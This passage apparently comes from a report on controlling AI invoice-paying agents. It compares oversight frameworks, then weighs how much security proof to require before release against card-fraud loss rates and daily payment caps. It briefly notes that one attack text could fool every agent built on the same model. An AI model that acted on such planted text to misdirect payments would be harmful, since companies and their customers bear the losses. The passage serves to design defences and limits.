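| SAFR | Voluntary | Not its focus | Check before every action | Tamper-evident log |
| Britain's SS1/23 | Can apply at larger banks | Yes, with independent validation | Restrictions on use where needed | Model inventory and documentation |
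| NIST's control catalogue | Voluntary for companies | Assessments of the controls | Least privilege and separation of duties | Audit logs |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary | Yes, by a third party | Limits on tool calls | Activity logs |

### How much proof to require before release

Supporters of bounded losses can point to payment cards. Card companies have never eliminated fraud, and banks and shops treat the losses as a cost of doing business. In recent years, the Nilson Report, a trade publication, has put those losses at between six and seven cents per $100 spent worldwide. Human clerks pay forged invoices too. On this view, a company that waits for proof that its agent can't be fooled will never release it, and will lose more in wages and late fees than a thief could take.

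The comparison also shows how demanding a card-like standard would be. If the invoice agent pays out its full €50,000 on each of 250 working days, it handles €12.5 million a year. At 6.5 cents per hundred, the acceptable loss would be about €8,100 a year. A single incident of €100,000 would use up about 12 years of that allowance. A loss limit caps the size of an incident but doesn't determine how often incidents happen, and a few months of trials can't establish that they are as rare as one in 12 years.

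People who want stricter proof argue that card networks have decades of loss data and established procedures for reversing payments, while the invoice agent has only a few months of records and sends bank transfers. Card fraud also consists of many separate thefts, whereas one successful attack text could work against every company that uses the same model. Davidovic and Tourpe add that companies may invest too little in security because some of the cost falls on others, such as customers, payment firms and the payment system itself. A company's own loss limit does not include those costs.

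Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different rules. Strict proof for R1 to R4 takes little work, because the gate is a page or two of code and the tests take only days, so there is little reason to release an agent without it. Nobody can offer such proof for R5, so the only choice is how much to risk. A company that couldn't absorb a loss of €100,000 could set the daily cap at €10,000 and limit the loss to €20,000. At an average of €1,250 per invoice, the agent would then pay eight invoices a day, and clerks would pay the rest.
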